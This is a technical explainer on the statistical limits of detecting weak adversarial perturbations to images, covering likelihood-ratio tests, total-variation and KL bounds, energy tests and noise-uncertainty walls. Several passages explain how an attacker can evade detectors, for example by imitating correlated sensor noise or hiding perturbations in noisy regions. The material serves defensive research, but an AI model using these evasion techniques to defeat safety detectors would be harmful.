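# Detection limits for weak adversarial perturbations when the noise distribution is unknown

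## What the detector has to decide, and what is unknown about the noise

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a learned model give a wrong output. In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy moved the values in a photograph up or down by about one grey level, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The photograph showed a panda, but GoogLeNet, a neural network that classifies images, labelled the altered copy a gibbon, according to the review *Adversarial Examples* (2017). A person would not notice the change. Deep networks still have this weakness, which is the starting point of *GraphRectify* (2026).

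A detector examines each input and flags those that look perturbed. Clean inputs also vary, because cameras are noisy and scenes differ, and below some strength a perturbation cannot be distinguished from that variation. Finding that limit is a statistical problem, made harder because the detector's builder seldom knows exactly how clean inputs vary.

### How small changes have large effects

Goodfellow and colleagues named their method the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For each value in the image, they calculated whether a slight increase would raise or lower the network's error, then moved the value by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the error.

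A linear model shows why such tiny steps are enough. It multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average magnitude m, and every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by εmn. This change grows with n, even though no value moves by more than ε. Random steps of the same size would mostly cancel out in the sum.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that a linear classifier tolerates random noise larger than the smallest adversarial change by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of input values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values (three per pixel), their bounds put the factor between about 120 and 270 when the noise has at most a 1% chance of flipping the label. Deep networks are not linear, so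 this range is only a guide, but an attacker can still stay far below the level of random noise that a model tolerates.

The size of a perturbation has two common measures, and a claim about "small" perturbations means little unless it specifies which one it uses. The max norm is the largest change to any single value. The Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A pattern that moves all 150,528 values by 1 grey level has a max norm of 1 and a Euclidean length of about 388, while a patch that moves only 100 values by 100 levels each has a max norm of 100 and a Euclidean length of 1,000.

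Most attack papers limit how much any pixel can change, and the limit is usually well above one grey level. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) allowed 16 levels out of 255, and *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) mostly allowed 8.

### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A threshold detector reduces each input to one number, the score, and flags the input when the score exceeds a fixed value, the threshold. Corbino's score is the energy in the differences between neighbouring pixels divided by the energy in the pixel values. FGSM noise is grainy and raises this ratio, but a smooth ripple of the same amplitude left it within 1% of its clean value. A score measures one feature of an input, so a perturbation of any size can go undetected if it does not change that feature.

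The detector can make two kinds of error. It flags a clean input (a false alarm) with probability α, the false-alarm rate, and passes a perturbed input (a miss) with probability β, the miss rate. The detector's power is 1 − β.

Suppose the scores of clean inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, and those of perturbed inputs follow the same curve centred on 2. The curves overlap, and the threshold has to go somewhere:

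| Threshold | False alarms (α) | Misses (β) | Total error (α + β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 31.7% |
| 1.64 | 5.0% | 36.1% | 41.1% |
| 2.33 | 1.0% | 62.8% | 63.8% |

Moving the threshold to the right makes the detector flag fewer clean inputs but miss more perturbed ones. Because the curves overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors. Their sum is smallest where the curves cross, but the false alarm rate there is 15.9%, which is too high for a detector that examines thousands of clean images an hour.

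The same happens with real scores. Yun and colleagues tested their detector against FGSM on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. It caught 57.67% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, 86.79% at 5% and 95.42% at 10%. The best of these settings depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which uses radiological images, therefore leaves the threshold to be chosen for each problem.

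### What counts as noise

For a detector, noise is whatever makes its measurements vary when nobody has interfered. The noise distribution is the probability law of that variation.

Part of the noise comes from the sensor. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) models a recorded image as the clean signal plus four terms: shot noise, which depends on signal strength; read noise from the electronics; banding, which shifts whole rows of pixels together; and quantization noise from rounding to digital levels.

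The larger difficulty is often the variation among clean inputs. A deployed detector receives one image, with no unperturbed copy to compare it with. Yun and colleagues work around this by training small networks on clean images to reconstruct the classifier's intermediate features from its last layer, and they treat a poor reconstruction as suspicious. Because the comparison is with clean images in general, an unusual clean image can also look suspicious.

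In Corbino's experiment on one photograph of peppers, FGSM raised the score to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps instead of one, raised it to between 1.9 and 2.2 times. In use, a detector would have to distinguish a doubling of the score from the ordinary differences between clean photographs (gravel has far more fine detail than a clear sky). Testing a single image cannot establish whether it could. Corbino's rule does set the threshold from a separate collection of clean images, which is the right remedy, but the paper reports no false-alarm rate for it.

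### Four kinds of ignorance

The detector's builder may not know the noise level. In the low-light model, the variance of the shot noise equals the camera's gain times the clean signal, so bright regions are noisier than dark ones, and changing the gain changes the noise in both. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) therefore estimates noise parameters at several ISO (sensitivity) settings.

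Two noise distributions with the same standard deviation can have different shapes, and so differ greatly in how often they produce extreme values. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) found long tails in measured read noise, which engineers often treat as Gaussian, and replaced the Gaussian with a more flexible family of distributions. The length of the tail matters more for detection than for most other uses of a noise model. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than four standard deviations about 3 times in 100,000. If the true tail is longer, a threshold set there will give more false alarms than calculated, perhaps many times more.

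The noise in one value may depend on the noise in another. Averaging 224 independent values shrinks their noise by a factor of about 15, but if a whole row shares one random offset, averaging along the row does not shrink that offset. A detector that assumes independence would then greatly underestimate the noise in the average. *CARD* (2025) reports that such correlation is common in cameras that read out an image row by row, and estimates it for one such camera from dark frames, which are exposures without light.

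**Drift.** The noise can change after the detector's builder has measured it, even if the measurements were correct. Yun and colleagues set a threshold for 5% false alarms on ordinary clean images, then applied it to harmlessly altered ones. Changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on the false-alarm rate, but added Gaussian noise raised it to 35.00% and pixelation to 78.78%. New thresholds, set on clean images with the same alterations, brought the rate back to between 4.50% and 5.36% in all five tested conditions. Drift can therefore be corrected if someone notices it and can collect clean images under the new conditions.

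### Any change, or only harmful change

"Detecting perturbations" can mean either flagging any deliberate or accidental change to the input, or flagging only changes that make the model err.

Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2021), in *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?*, report figures that show the difference between detecting any change and detecting harmful change. Their CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified 8.92% of clean images. Random noise of up to 8 levels out of 255 per value raised the error rate only to 9.41%, whereas a PGD attack within the same limit raised it to 99.17%. A detector of any change should flag both the noisy and the attacked images, but a detector of harmful change should pass nearly all the noisy ones.

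Kalaria and colleagues wanted the second kind. Their detector reconstructs the image as if the classifier's answer were right, so a wrong answer tends to give a bad reconstruction. Its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen altered image looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, was 0.514 for random noise and 0.78 for PGD, where 0.5 is guessing. On handwritten digits, two other methods they ran as detectors scored 0.61 and 0.72 on random noise. Kalaria and colleagues count this as a fault, though it would be a modest success for someone checking whether a file has been tampered with.

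Harmless processing can also resemble an attack. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) compares how various alterations shift the outputs of a set of deepfake detectors. Resaving an image as a JPEG produced a pattern of shifts with a cosine similarity above 0.92 to that of an attack (1 is a perfect match). In this test, weaker Gaussian noise resembled an attack more closely than stronger noise did, with a similarity of 0.890 at a standard deviation of 0.02 and 0.682 at 0.05.

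Some detector designers build the distinction into the threshold. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), which concerns robots that act on camera images, pastes random noise patches into clean images and sets the threshold so that fewer than 5% of the patched images cause an alarm.

The choice of task also changes a single detector's reported success. Yun and colleagues' detector flagged 90.46% of images attacked with the Carlini-Wagner method, which searches for a perturbation by optimization, at a 5% false alarm rate. They reported a higher figure for the whole system, 96.14%, because they also counted an attack as defeated when the classifier gave the right answer.

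Limits that follow from the noise alone apply to the first task. Knowledge of the model can help identify which patterns to test for, but it does not make any given pattern stronger relative to the noise.

### Outsiders and insiders

The detection problem also depends on whether the attacker sees the noisy data before choosing the perturbation. An insider does, while an outsider chooses it before the noise is drawn.

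*Can we spot a fake?* (Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin, 2024) defines the difference between outsiders and insiders. Let X be the clean data, T the set of changes open to the attacker, r their scale, and A the set of inputs that the detector passes. Against an outsider, the probability that X + rt lands in A must be small for each fixed t in T. Against an insider, who can pick a different t for every draw of X, the probability that X + rt lands in A for at least one t in T must be small. The second condition is at least as strict as the first, which is why insiders are harder to detect.

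A sticker placed in a scene is an example of an outsider's attack, because whoever printed it could not know the sensor noise in a photograph not yet taken. Adversarial patches in a robot's field of view are similar. Someone who alters the captured file can act as an insider, but the definition depends on whether the attacker's choice depended on the noise, not on where the change enters. A person who adds the same prepared pattern to every captured file is still an outsider. An FGSM attack calculated from the exact file depends on that file's noise, so it is formally an insider's attack, even if the attacker only wanted to fool the classifier and made no effort to hide.

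### A worked example

A camera might deliver colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, with sensor noise that shifts each of the 150,528 values by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 grey levels. An attacker then adds or subtracts 1 grey level at every value, which is 0.2 noise standard deviations. A change of about 1 grey level per value fooled GoogLeNet. The perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 388 grey levels, and the noise has one of about 1,940. Any single value is nearly useless as evidence because the noise routinely moves it several times as far as the attacker does. If detection is possible, it requires pooling the values.

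The example rests on three simplifying assumptions. The first is that the detector has the clean image and can subtract it, which leaves either noise alone or noise plus the perturbation. This makes detection easier by removing all the variation among scenes, so a real detector without the clean image can do no better.

Second, the noise is Gaussian, equally strong everywhere and independent from value to value. *Image Restoration Learning via Noisy Supervision in the Fourier Domain* (2025) describes this as the most widely used noise model, but finds it inadequate for noise that depends on the signal. *SNIC* (2025) calls it unrealistic for the same reason. The error could favour either the detector or the attacker, because correlation in the noise may help to expose a perturbation if the detector knows about it, but may hide one if it doesn't.

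Third, the example ignores rounding to whole grey levels and the cut-off at 0 and 255. Rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29 levels, which would raise the total noise from 5 to about 5.01. Rounding would matter much more with a nearly noiseless sensor, because it could then erase a faint pattern in the scene before the image reached the file.

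## Calculating the lowest possible error when the noise is known

In the worked example, the attacker shifts each value by 0.2 noise standard deviations. The attacker is an outsider, whose pattern does not depend on the noise. If the detector's builder knows the noise distribution exactly, a short calculation gives the lowest error that any detector could reach on such a shift.

### The best test and the overlap bound

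Let p₀(x) be the probability density of a measurement x from a clean input, and p₁(x) its density when the input carries the perturbation. Any detector that makes no random choices flags x exactly when x lies in some fixed region R of possible measurements. Its false-alarm rate α is the probability of R under p₀, and its power is the probability of R under p₁.

The builder wants as much power as possible for a fixed false-alarm rate α. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem in 1933 using the likelihood ratio, p₁(x)/p₀(x), which measures how much more probable x is with the perturbation than without it. By their lemma, a test that flags x when this ratio exceeds a threshold, set so that the false-alarm rate equals α, has at least as much power as any other test with a false-alarm rate of at most α.

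The proof resembles shopping on a fixed budget. Including a measurement x in the region R costs p₀(x) in false alarms and buys p₁(x) in power. The best use of the budget is to take the measurements with the highest ratio first and stop when the money runs out. Any other selection of the same cost must replace some of these with measurements that buy less power per false alarm. (If many measurements tie at the threshold, the test may have to flag a random share of them to spend exactly α.)

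A bound on the total error follows in two lines. Write P₀(R) and P₁(R) for the two probabilities of R. Then

α + β = P₀(R) + 1 − P₁(R) = 1 − [P₁(R) − P₀(R)].

The bracket is largest when R contains every x at which p₁ exceeds p₀ and no x at which p₀ is larger. Its maximum is the total variation distance (TV), which is 1 minus the overlap of the two distributions. TV is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. So no test has a total error below 1 − TV, and the likelihood-ratio test with a threshold of 1 reaches that value.

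*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) uses this bound to study whether software can tell machine-written text from human writing. The proof holds for any kind of x, so several results from the debate about text detection also apply to perturbed images.

### One score with a small shift

Suppose a clean score follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the perturbation moves the mean to d. The likelihood ratio is exp(dx − d²/2), which rises with x, so the best test simply flags high scores. The two densities cross at d/2. The probability of exceeding d/2 is Φ(d/2) for a perturbed score and 1 − Φ(d/2) for a clean one, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The difference between them is

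TV = 2Φ(d/2) − 1.

For a shift of d = 2 standard deviations, the formula gives a TV of 0.683, so the total error is at least 31.7%, the lowest total in the earlier table of thresholds. For d = 0.2, TV is 0.080, so a detector that looks at one value of the image has a total error of at least 92%, compared with 100% for blind guessing. For small shifts, TV is close to d/√(2π), or about 0.4d, a standard approximation that appears in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017). An attacker who halves a small perturbation therefore roughly halves the detector's advantage over guessing.

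The test performs worse at the low false-alarm rates that a working detector needs. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 2.33, and a perturbed score exceeds it with probability 1 − Φ(2.33 − 0.2), or about 1.7%. The test flags about 167 of every 10,000 perturbed values, compared with 100 of every 10,000 clean ones. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the power is 7.4%.

Rearranging the overlap bound shows that power can never exceed α + TV. At α = 1% this ceiling is 9.0%, about five times the true power. The Gaussian test reaches the ceiling only at a threshold of 0.1, where the false-alarm rate is an unusable 46%. The ceiling is still useful for showing that a performance target is out of reach. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that a detector with less than 1% false alarms and more than 90% power needs a TV of at least 0.89. Even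 that may not be enough. A Gaussian score needs a shift of 3.6 standard deviations to meet both targets, which corresponds to a TV of 0.93.

The formula assumes that the perturbation shifts the mean but doesn't change the covariance. When two Gaussians also differ in covariance, no closed form for TV is known in general, according to *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean* (2018), which gives upper and lower bounds within a constant factor of each other. *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians* (Bhattacharyya, Feng and Srivastava, 2025) gives algorithms that calculate TV to any chosen relative accuracy, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the dimension. A builder with a good Gaussian model of the noise can therefore calculate TV accurately instead of relying on a loose bound.

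### The area under the ROC curve

Papers on detectors often summarize performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots power against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* shows, for medical tests, that the AUC equals the probability of correctly ranking a random pair of one positive and one negative case. For the Gaussian score, the difference between a perturbed and a clean score has mean d and standard deviation √2, so the AUC is exactly Φ(d/√2), which is about 0.556 for d = 0.2.

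For distributions less convenient than the Gaussian, TV alone limits the area. The power at a false-alarm rate x is at most x + TV, and never more than 1. Integrating this ceiling over x from 0 to 1 yields

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

Sadasivan and colleagues state this as a theorem and prove it in full, and *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) repeats the derivation for detectors of generated images. In the example, the bound is 0.576, above the true value of 0.556.

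Shapiro (1999) derived upper and lower bounds for the area under the ROC curve before the debate about machine-written text, in *Bounds on the area under the ROC curve*. *Lower Bounds on Information Requirements for Causal Network Inference* (2021) gives the upper bound as 1 − (1 − √(1 − ρ²))²/2. Here ρ is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, the integral of √(p₀p₁), which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that never overlap. This expands to the earlier expression with √(1 − ρ²) in place of TV. Since √(1 − ρ²) is never smaller than TV, Shapiro's bound is looser, at 0.595 for the example, but it is useful where ρ is easier to calculate than TV.

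Chakraborty and colleagues claim that the likelihood-ratio test attains the TV bound on the area for any pair of distributions. The Gaussian score is a counterexample, because its best possible area is 0.556, which is below the bound. To attain the bound, a test must reach the upper limit on power at every false-alarm rate, but the lemma guarantees this at only one. Sadasivan and colleagues make the weaker, correct claim that for every clean distribution, some altered distribution attains the bound. Uniform noise on a fixed interval is a simple example. If the attack shifts the interval by 8% of its width, TV is 0.08 and the area is 0.5768, which equals the bound.

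### Bounds from KL divergence

TV has an awkward property for anyone who has to pool many measurements, which is that it does not add up. Multiplying 0.08 by 150,528 values gives about 12,000, which means nothing for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does add up over independent observations. It is the average of log(p₁/p₀) when the data come from p₁, and for a Gaussian shifted by d standard deviations it equals d²/2, or 0.02 in the example. (The logarithms are natural ones.)

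Two inequalities turn a KL divergence into a limit on TV, and so on every detector:

- Pinsker's inequality: TV ≤ √(KL/2).
- The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality: TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), which *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) traces to a 1978 paper by Bretagnolle and Huber.

Pinsker's is the tighter of the two up to a KL divergence of 1.594, as *On f-Divergences* (2018) calculates. At 2 it permits a TV of 1 and so gives no information, a point that *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) makes in recommending the other bound from there on. The Bhattacharyya coefficient supplies a third limit, TV ≤ √(1 − ρ²), which *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) proves with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For a Gaussian shift ρ is exp(−d²/8), so all three are easy to compare with the exact value:

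| Shift d | KL | Exact TV | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Bhattacharyya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.500 | 0.627 | 0.470 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.683 | 1 | 0.930 | 0.795 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.954 | no limit | 0.9998 | 0.991 |

These bounds are useful when the exact TV is too hard to compute, for example when the measurements depend on one another or the noise has an odd shape. They are unnecessary for a plain Gaussian shift. Pinsker's inequality works well for arguing that an attack is nearly undetectable, because its bound is close to the exact TV when KL is small. When KL is large, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality can still prove that some error must remain, though it can badly understate how much. For a Gaussian shift of 4, it guarantees a total error of only 0.0002, while the true minimum is 0.046.

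KL divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. Yu, Wei and Luo (2020) note in *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* that either order gives an upper bound on TV, so an analyst may calculate both and keep the smaller bound. The two orders give the same value for Gaussians that differ only in their means.

### A whole image when the pattern is known

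The shift in one value is too weak to reveal an attack, but the image has 150,528 values. Suppose first that the builder knows which pattern δ the attacker would add, perhaps because someone has recovered a prepared file. The builder wants to know whether a given image contains δ. As in the worked example, the detector can subtract the clean image, which leaves a list of deviations.

The likelihood ratio now depends on the deviations only through one sum. The detector multiplies each deviation by the corresponding entry of δ and adds up the products. If the image is clean, the sum has mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖δ‖, where σ is the noise level and ‖δ‖ the Euclidean length of the pattern. If the image contains the pattern, the mean is ‖δ‖². The shift, in standard deviations, is therefore

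d = ‖δ‖/σ.

In the worked example, the shift is 388/5, or about 78. The KL divergence gives the same answer, since 150,528 × 0.02 is about 3,011, which equals 78²/2 up to rounding. With a shift that large, both error rates are practically zero.

The builder would need only a small part of the image. A false-alarm rate of 1% and a power of 99% require a shift of 4.65, which takes about 540 values, and a square of 14 by 14 pixels contains 588. By using the whole image, the builder could detect a far weaker attack, down to about 0.06 grey levels per value.

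If the noise is independent and equally strong everywhere, two patterns of equal length are equally easy to detect, whatever their max norms or arrangements. If the noise is correlated, the arrangement matters. For example, each row of the sensor might also pick up a random offset, with a standard deviation of 1 grey level, that all 672 values in the row share. A pattern that raises every value in the image by 1 then gives the best test a shift of only about 15, because each row of the pattern resembles a row offset. A pattern that alternates between plus and minus 1, so that every row sums to zero, still gives a shift of 78. An attacker who knows the sensor can therefore make a pattern harder to detect by imitating the sensor's correlated noise.

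Builders seldom know the exact pattern, but they may have a list of candidates. They can then run the test for every candidate and raise the threshold to keep the total false alarm rate at or below 1%. With 1,000 candidates the threshold rises from 2.33 to about 4.3, and with a million to about 5.6. A shift of 78 is far above both. The approach fails when the list contains every possible arrangement of plus and minus signs, because there are 2 to the power 150,528 of them and the threshold would rise to about 457, well above the shift.

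### A whole image when the pattern is unknown

When nothing is known about the signs, the obvious choice is the energy test, which ignores them. It divides each deviation by σ, sums the squares of the results and flags the image if the total is too high.

In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, Smirnov (2024) calculates the mean and variance of the squared deviations when a pattern fixed in advance shifts each value by plus or minus *a* noise standard deviations. In these units, the square of a clean deviation has mean 1 and variance 2. Adding the pattern changes the mean to 1 + *a*² and the variance to 2(1 + 2*a*²). The sum over *n* values therefore rises by *na*² on average, and its standard deviation for a clean image is √(2*n*). For *a* = 0.2 and *n* = 150,528, the sum rises by about 6,021 and the standard deviation is about 549, so the rise is about 11 standard deviations.

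A shift of 11 still makes detection easy. With a threshold about halfway between the two means, Chebyshev's inequality, which Smirnov uses and which holds whatever the shape of the distribution, limits each error rate to about 3.5%. A sum of so many independent terms is very nearly Gaussian, and on that basis both rates are below one in ten million. So if the noise really is known, an outsider who moves every value by 1 grey level is caught, even though the change is a fifth of the noise at each value. (The attack raises the energy by only 4%, so the result depends heavily on knowing the noise level.)

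Against weaker attacks the two tests part company. The table gives the shift for each, and the power at a 1% false-alarm rate:

| Change per value (grey levels) | Shift, known pattern | Power | Shift, energy test | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | ~100% | 11 | ~100% |
| 0.5 | 39 | ~100% | 2.7 | 66% |
| 0.25 | 19 | ~100% | 0.69 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 7.8 | ~100% | 0.11 | 1.3% |
| 0.05 | 3.9 | 94% | 0.03 | 1.1% |

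Halving the perturbation halves the shift of the known-pattern test but quarters the shift of the energy test. Let ℓ be the Euclidean length of the pattern in noise standard deviations, which is 78 in the worked example. The known-pattern test has a shift of ℓ. The energy test has a shift of ℓ²/√(2n), because the pattern adds ℓ² to the sum of squared deviations, while the noise makes that sum fluctuate by √(2n). Squaring also produces cross-products between pattern and noise, but these are negative as often as positive and average to zero. To keep the energy test's shift fixed as n grows, ℓ must grow in proportion to n^(1/4).

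For this image n^(1/4) is about 20, which gives the rough scale, in noise standard deviations, of the perturbation length needed for detection. The exact length depends on the error rates. Detecting a perturbation with 99% power and 1% false alarms requires a length of about 51 noise standard deviations, or 0.65 grey levels per value. This is roughly eleven times the length needed when the pattern is known.

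No test can beat the energy test's n^(1/4) scale against attacks spread over the whole image. Chhor, Mukherjee and Sen (2022), in *Sparse Signal Detection in Heteroscedastic Gaussian Sequence Models*, measure a test by its false-alarm rate plus its worst miss rate over all patterns of at least a given length. If the pattern may touch every value and the noise is equally strong throughout, the smallest length at which any test can succeed is σn^(1/4) times a constant that depends only on the tolerated error. They prove this by constructing a test that works above this scale and showing that no test works below it.

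The impossibility half uses an attacker who picks signs at random. In a simplified version that fits the worked example, the attacker tosses a coin for each value to decide between plus and minus a. The chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared likelihood ratio on clean images minus 1, is then close to exp(na⁴/2) − 1. Chhor and colleagues use the fact that the square of TV cannot exceed this divergence. Since na⁴/2 is the square of the energy test's shift, TV is almost zero when that shift is almost zero, and every other test fails too. At 0.1 grey levels per value, the divergence is 0.012, TV is at most 0.11, and the total error is at least 0.89. The average error over coin tosses cannot exceed the error for the worst single pattern, so for any test, at least one fixed pattern of signs causes a total error this high, although a builder who knew that pattern could detect it almost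 every time.

Yu and colleagues arrive at the same scale from the attacker's side. They study a radio sender who hides a transmission in background noise by making the signal look like Gaussian noise. As the message gets longer, TV tends to 1 and the listener detects the transmission if the ratio of signal power to noise power shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/2), while TV tends to 0 if the ratio shrinks faster. A power ratio of n^(−1/2) per value corresponds to a signal vector of length n^(1/4). For the image, this is 0.25 grey levels per value, where the table shows the energy test at 5% power. When the signal is Gaussian, the likelihood ratio depends on the data only through the energy, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the energy test is the best possible test.

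The limit in the worked example changes if the noise level varies from value to value, as it does between bright and dark parts of a photograph. The scale σn^(1/4) then becomes the fourth root of the sum of all the σ⁴, which depends mostly on the noisiest values. If half the values had a noise level of 2 and half a level of 8, the scale would be 133 grey levels, compared with 98 for a uniform level of 5. The attacker would do best to hide the pattern in the noisy half.

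The other departure is an attack on only a few values. If an attacker changes one value by 8 noise standard deviations, or 40 grey levels, the energy statistic shifts by only 64/549, or about 0.12, of its own standard deviation, so the energy test will rarely detect the change. A test based only on the largest deviation in the image, with its threshold set at 5.4 for a 1% false-alarm rate, detects it more than 99% of the time. The limit for concentrated attacks is therefore well below n^(1/4). A builder concerned about both kinds of attack can run both tests and split the permitted false alarms between them.

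### Why no feature extractor can raise the limit

Most practical detectors use features that a neural network computes from the image. The data-processing inequality implies that no network can make a faint perturbation easier to detect than the raw pixels allow.

Any test on features can also be run on raw images, with the same errors, by applying the feature extractor first. The best test on raw images is therefore at least as good as the best test on features. Since the lowest total error is 1 − TV, the TV between clean and perturbed features cannot exceed the TV between clean and perturbed images. This holds for a network of any size, however it was trained, and even if it adds randomness of its own.

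The same holds for KL divergence, and *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) uses that version to define attacks that stay hidden from every possible anomaly detector, including learned ones. The proof uses the chain rule, by which the divergence of a pair of variables equals the divergence of the first plus the average remaining divergence of the second once the first is fixed. Once the image is fixed, the features have the same distribution with or without an attack, so the divergence of the image and features together equals that of the image alone. Taken in the other order, the joint divergence equals that of the features plus a nonnegative term, so the features' divergence cannot exceed the image's.

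Processing can easily lose evidence, however. If a detector first averages each 2 by 2 block of pixels in every colour channel, the noise falls from 5 to 2.5 grey levels. A pattern that is constant within each block keeps its shift of 78, but a pattern with random signs partly cancels out, and its shift drops to about 39. The energy test is also an extreme feature extractor, since it reduces 150,528 numbers to a single total. For a known pattern, this lowers the shift from 78 to 11.

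Learned features often improve real detectors, which doesn't contradict the inequality. The inequality compares the best test on raw images with the best test on features, and the best test on raw images requires full knowledge of both distributions, which nobody has for photographs. A practical detector therefore starts with an error far above the minimum, and training can reduce that error by supplying knowledge that the detector's builder could not write down.

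Part of that knowledge concerns the attack. Suppose training yields a direction whose cosine similarity to the attacker's pattern is c. A test along that direction has a shift of 78c, which exceeds the energy test's shift of 11 once c is above about 0.14. The weaker the attack, the lower the similarity needed to beat the energy test. At 0.25 grey levels per value, where the energy test has 5% power, a test along a direction with a similarity of 0.25 has a shift of nearly 5 and detects more than 99% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate. Training helps only if attacks have something in common. If the attacker tosses a coin for each value, there is nothing to learn, and the limit from the chi-squared divergence applies to a neural network as it does to any other test.

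The worked example gave the detector the clean photograph to subtract, but a deployed detector has to estimate that photograph. The networks that Yun and colleagues trained to reconstruct a classifier's features from clean images do something similar. A better estimate leaves less variation among scenes mixed in with the evidence, so it can improve detection considerably, but it can't take the detector past the limit for the raw image. Going past that limit requires new data, such as a second camera or more images of the same scene.

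## Calculating what uncertainty about the noise costs

In the worked example, the attack raised the energy by only 4%, which the energy test detected as a shift of 11 standard deviations. A camera slightly noisier than its builder believes produces a similar rise without an attack. Suppose the builder sets the threshold for 1% false alarms assuming a noise level of exactly 5 grey levels, but the true level is 5.05. Clean images then have 2% more energy than expected, and the test flags 99.9% of them.

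A cautious builder raises the threshold to allow for such errors, and the higher threshold lets weak attacks through.

### The wall for the energy test

Let σ² be the builder's best estimate of the noise variance. The true variance could lie anywhere between σ²/ρ and ρσ², where ρ > 1. Let P be the power of the perturbation, the average of its squared changes. The energy test averages the squared deviations over n values and compares the result with a threshold.

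For a clean image, this average settles near the true noise variance as n grows, and that could be as high as ρσ². To avoid false alarms at every possible noise level, the builder must put the threshold slightly above ρσ². For a perturbed image, the average settles near P plus the true noise variance, which could be as low as σ²/ρ. The test is certain to catch the attack only if P + σ²/ρ exceeds ρσ², or

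P/σ² > ρ − 1/ρ.

The left side is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), with the perturbation as the signal. The right side is the SNR wall, below which the test fails however many values it uses. The number of values, n, does not appear in the condition because summing more values makes the two averages fluctuate less but does not change the levels they fluctuate around.

Just above the wall, detection is possible but very slow. Porr and Muñoz Bohollo (2023), in *BCI-Walls*, calculate how slow for a different problem, that of picking up deliberate changes in brain activity from scalp electrodes amid muscle noise. They adapt a derivation that Tandra and colleagues made for radio receivers. When the SNR is small, the number of values needed is about

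n = 2(z_α + z_β)² / [SNR − (ρ − 1/ρ)]²,

where a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z_α with probability α and z_β with probability β (2.33 for a probability of 1%).

In the worked example, the perturbation has a power of 1 and the noise a variance of 25, so the SNR is 0.04. If the builder knows the noise standard deviation to within 1%, ρ is 1.01 squared, or 1.0201, and the wall is at 0.0398, just below the attack's SNR. Detecting the attack 99% of the time with a 1% false alarm rate would still take more than a billion values, or over 7,000 images that all carry an attack and share one noise level. If the uncertainty is 2%, the wall is at 0.079, nearly twice the attack's SNR, and no number of images is enough.

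The table converts the wall into grey levels per value. The last column gives the weakest change that the test can detect in one image with 99% power and a 1% false-alarm rate, wherever the noise level lies within its range.

| Uncertainty in noise standard deviation | SNR wall | Wall in grey levels | Weakest change caught in one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
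| 0.5% | 0.020 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 1% | 0.040 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 2% | 0.079 | 1.41 | 1.56 |
| 5% | 0.195 | 2.21 | 2.31 |
| 10% | 0.384 | 3.10 | 3.18 |

The builder must know the noise standard deviation to within just under 0.6%, or about 0.03 grey levels, to be sure of catching a change of 1 grey level in a single image. For a small relative uncertainty u, the wall is close to 4u, so the weakest detectable change is about 2σ√u. Catching an attack half as strong therefore requires knowing the noise level four times as precisely.

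Radio engineers met this problem first because they also look for weak signals in noise of uncertain strength. *Cooperative Sequential Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for OFDM* (2010) reports results for an energy detector whose noise power is uncertain by a factor of 1.08 either way, or about 4% in standard deviation. The detector found 27.85% of transmissions at a 5% false-alarm rate when its threshold was set for the highest noise level. It found 99.95% when there were timing, frequency and hardware errors but no uncertainty about the noise.

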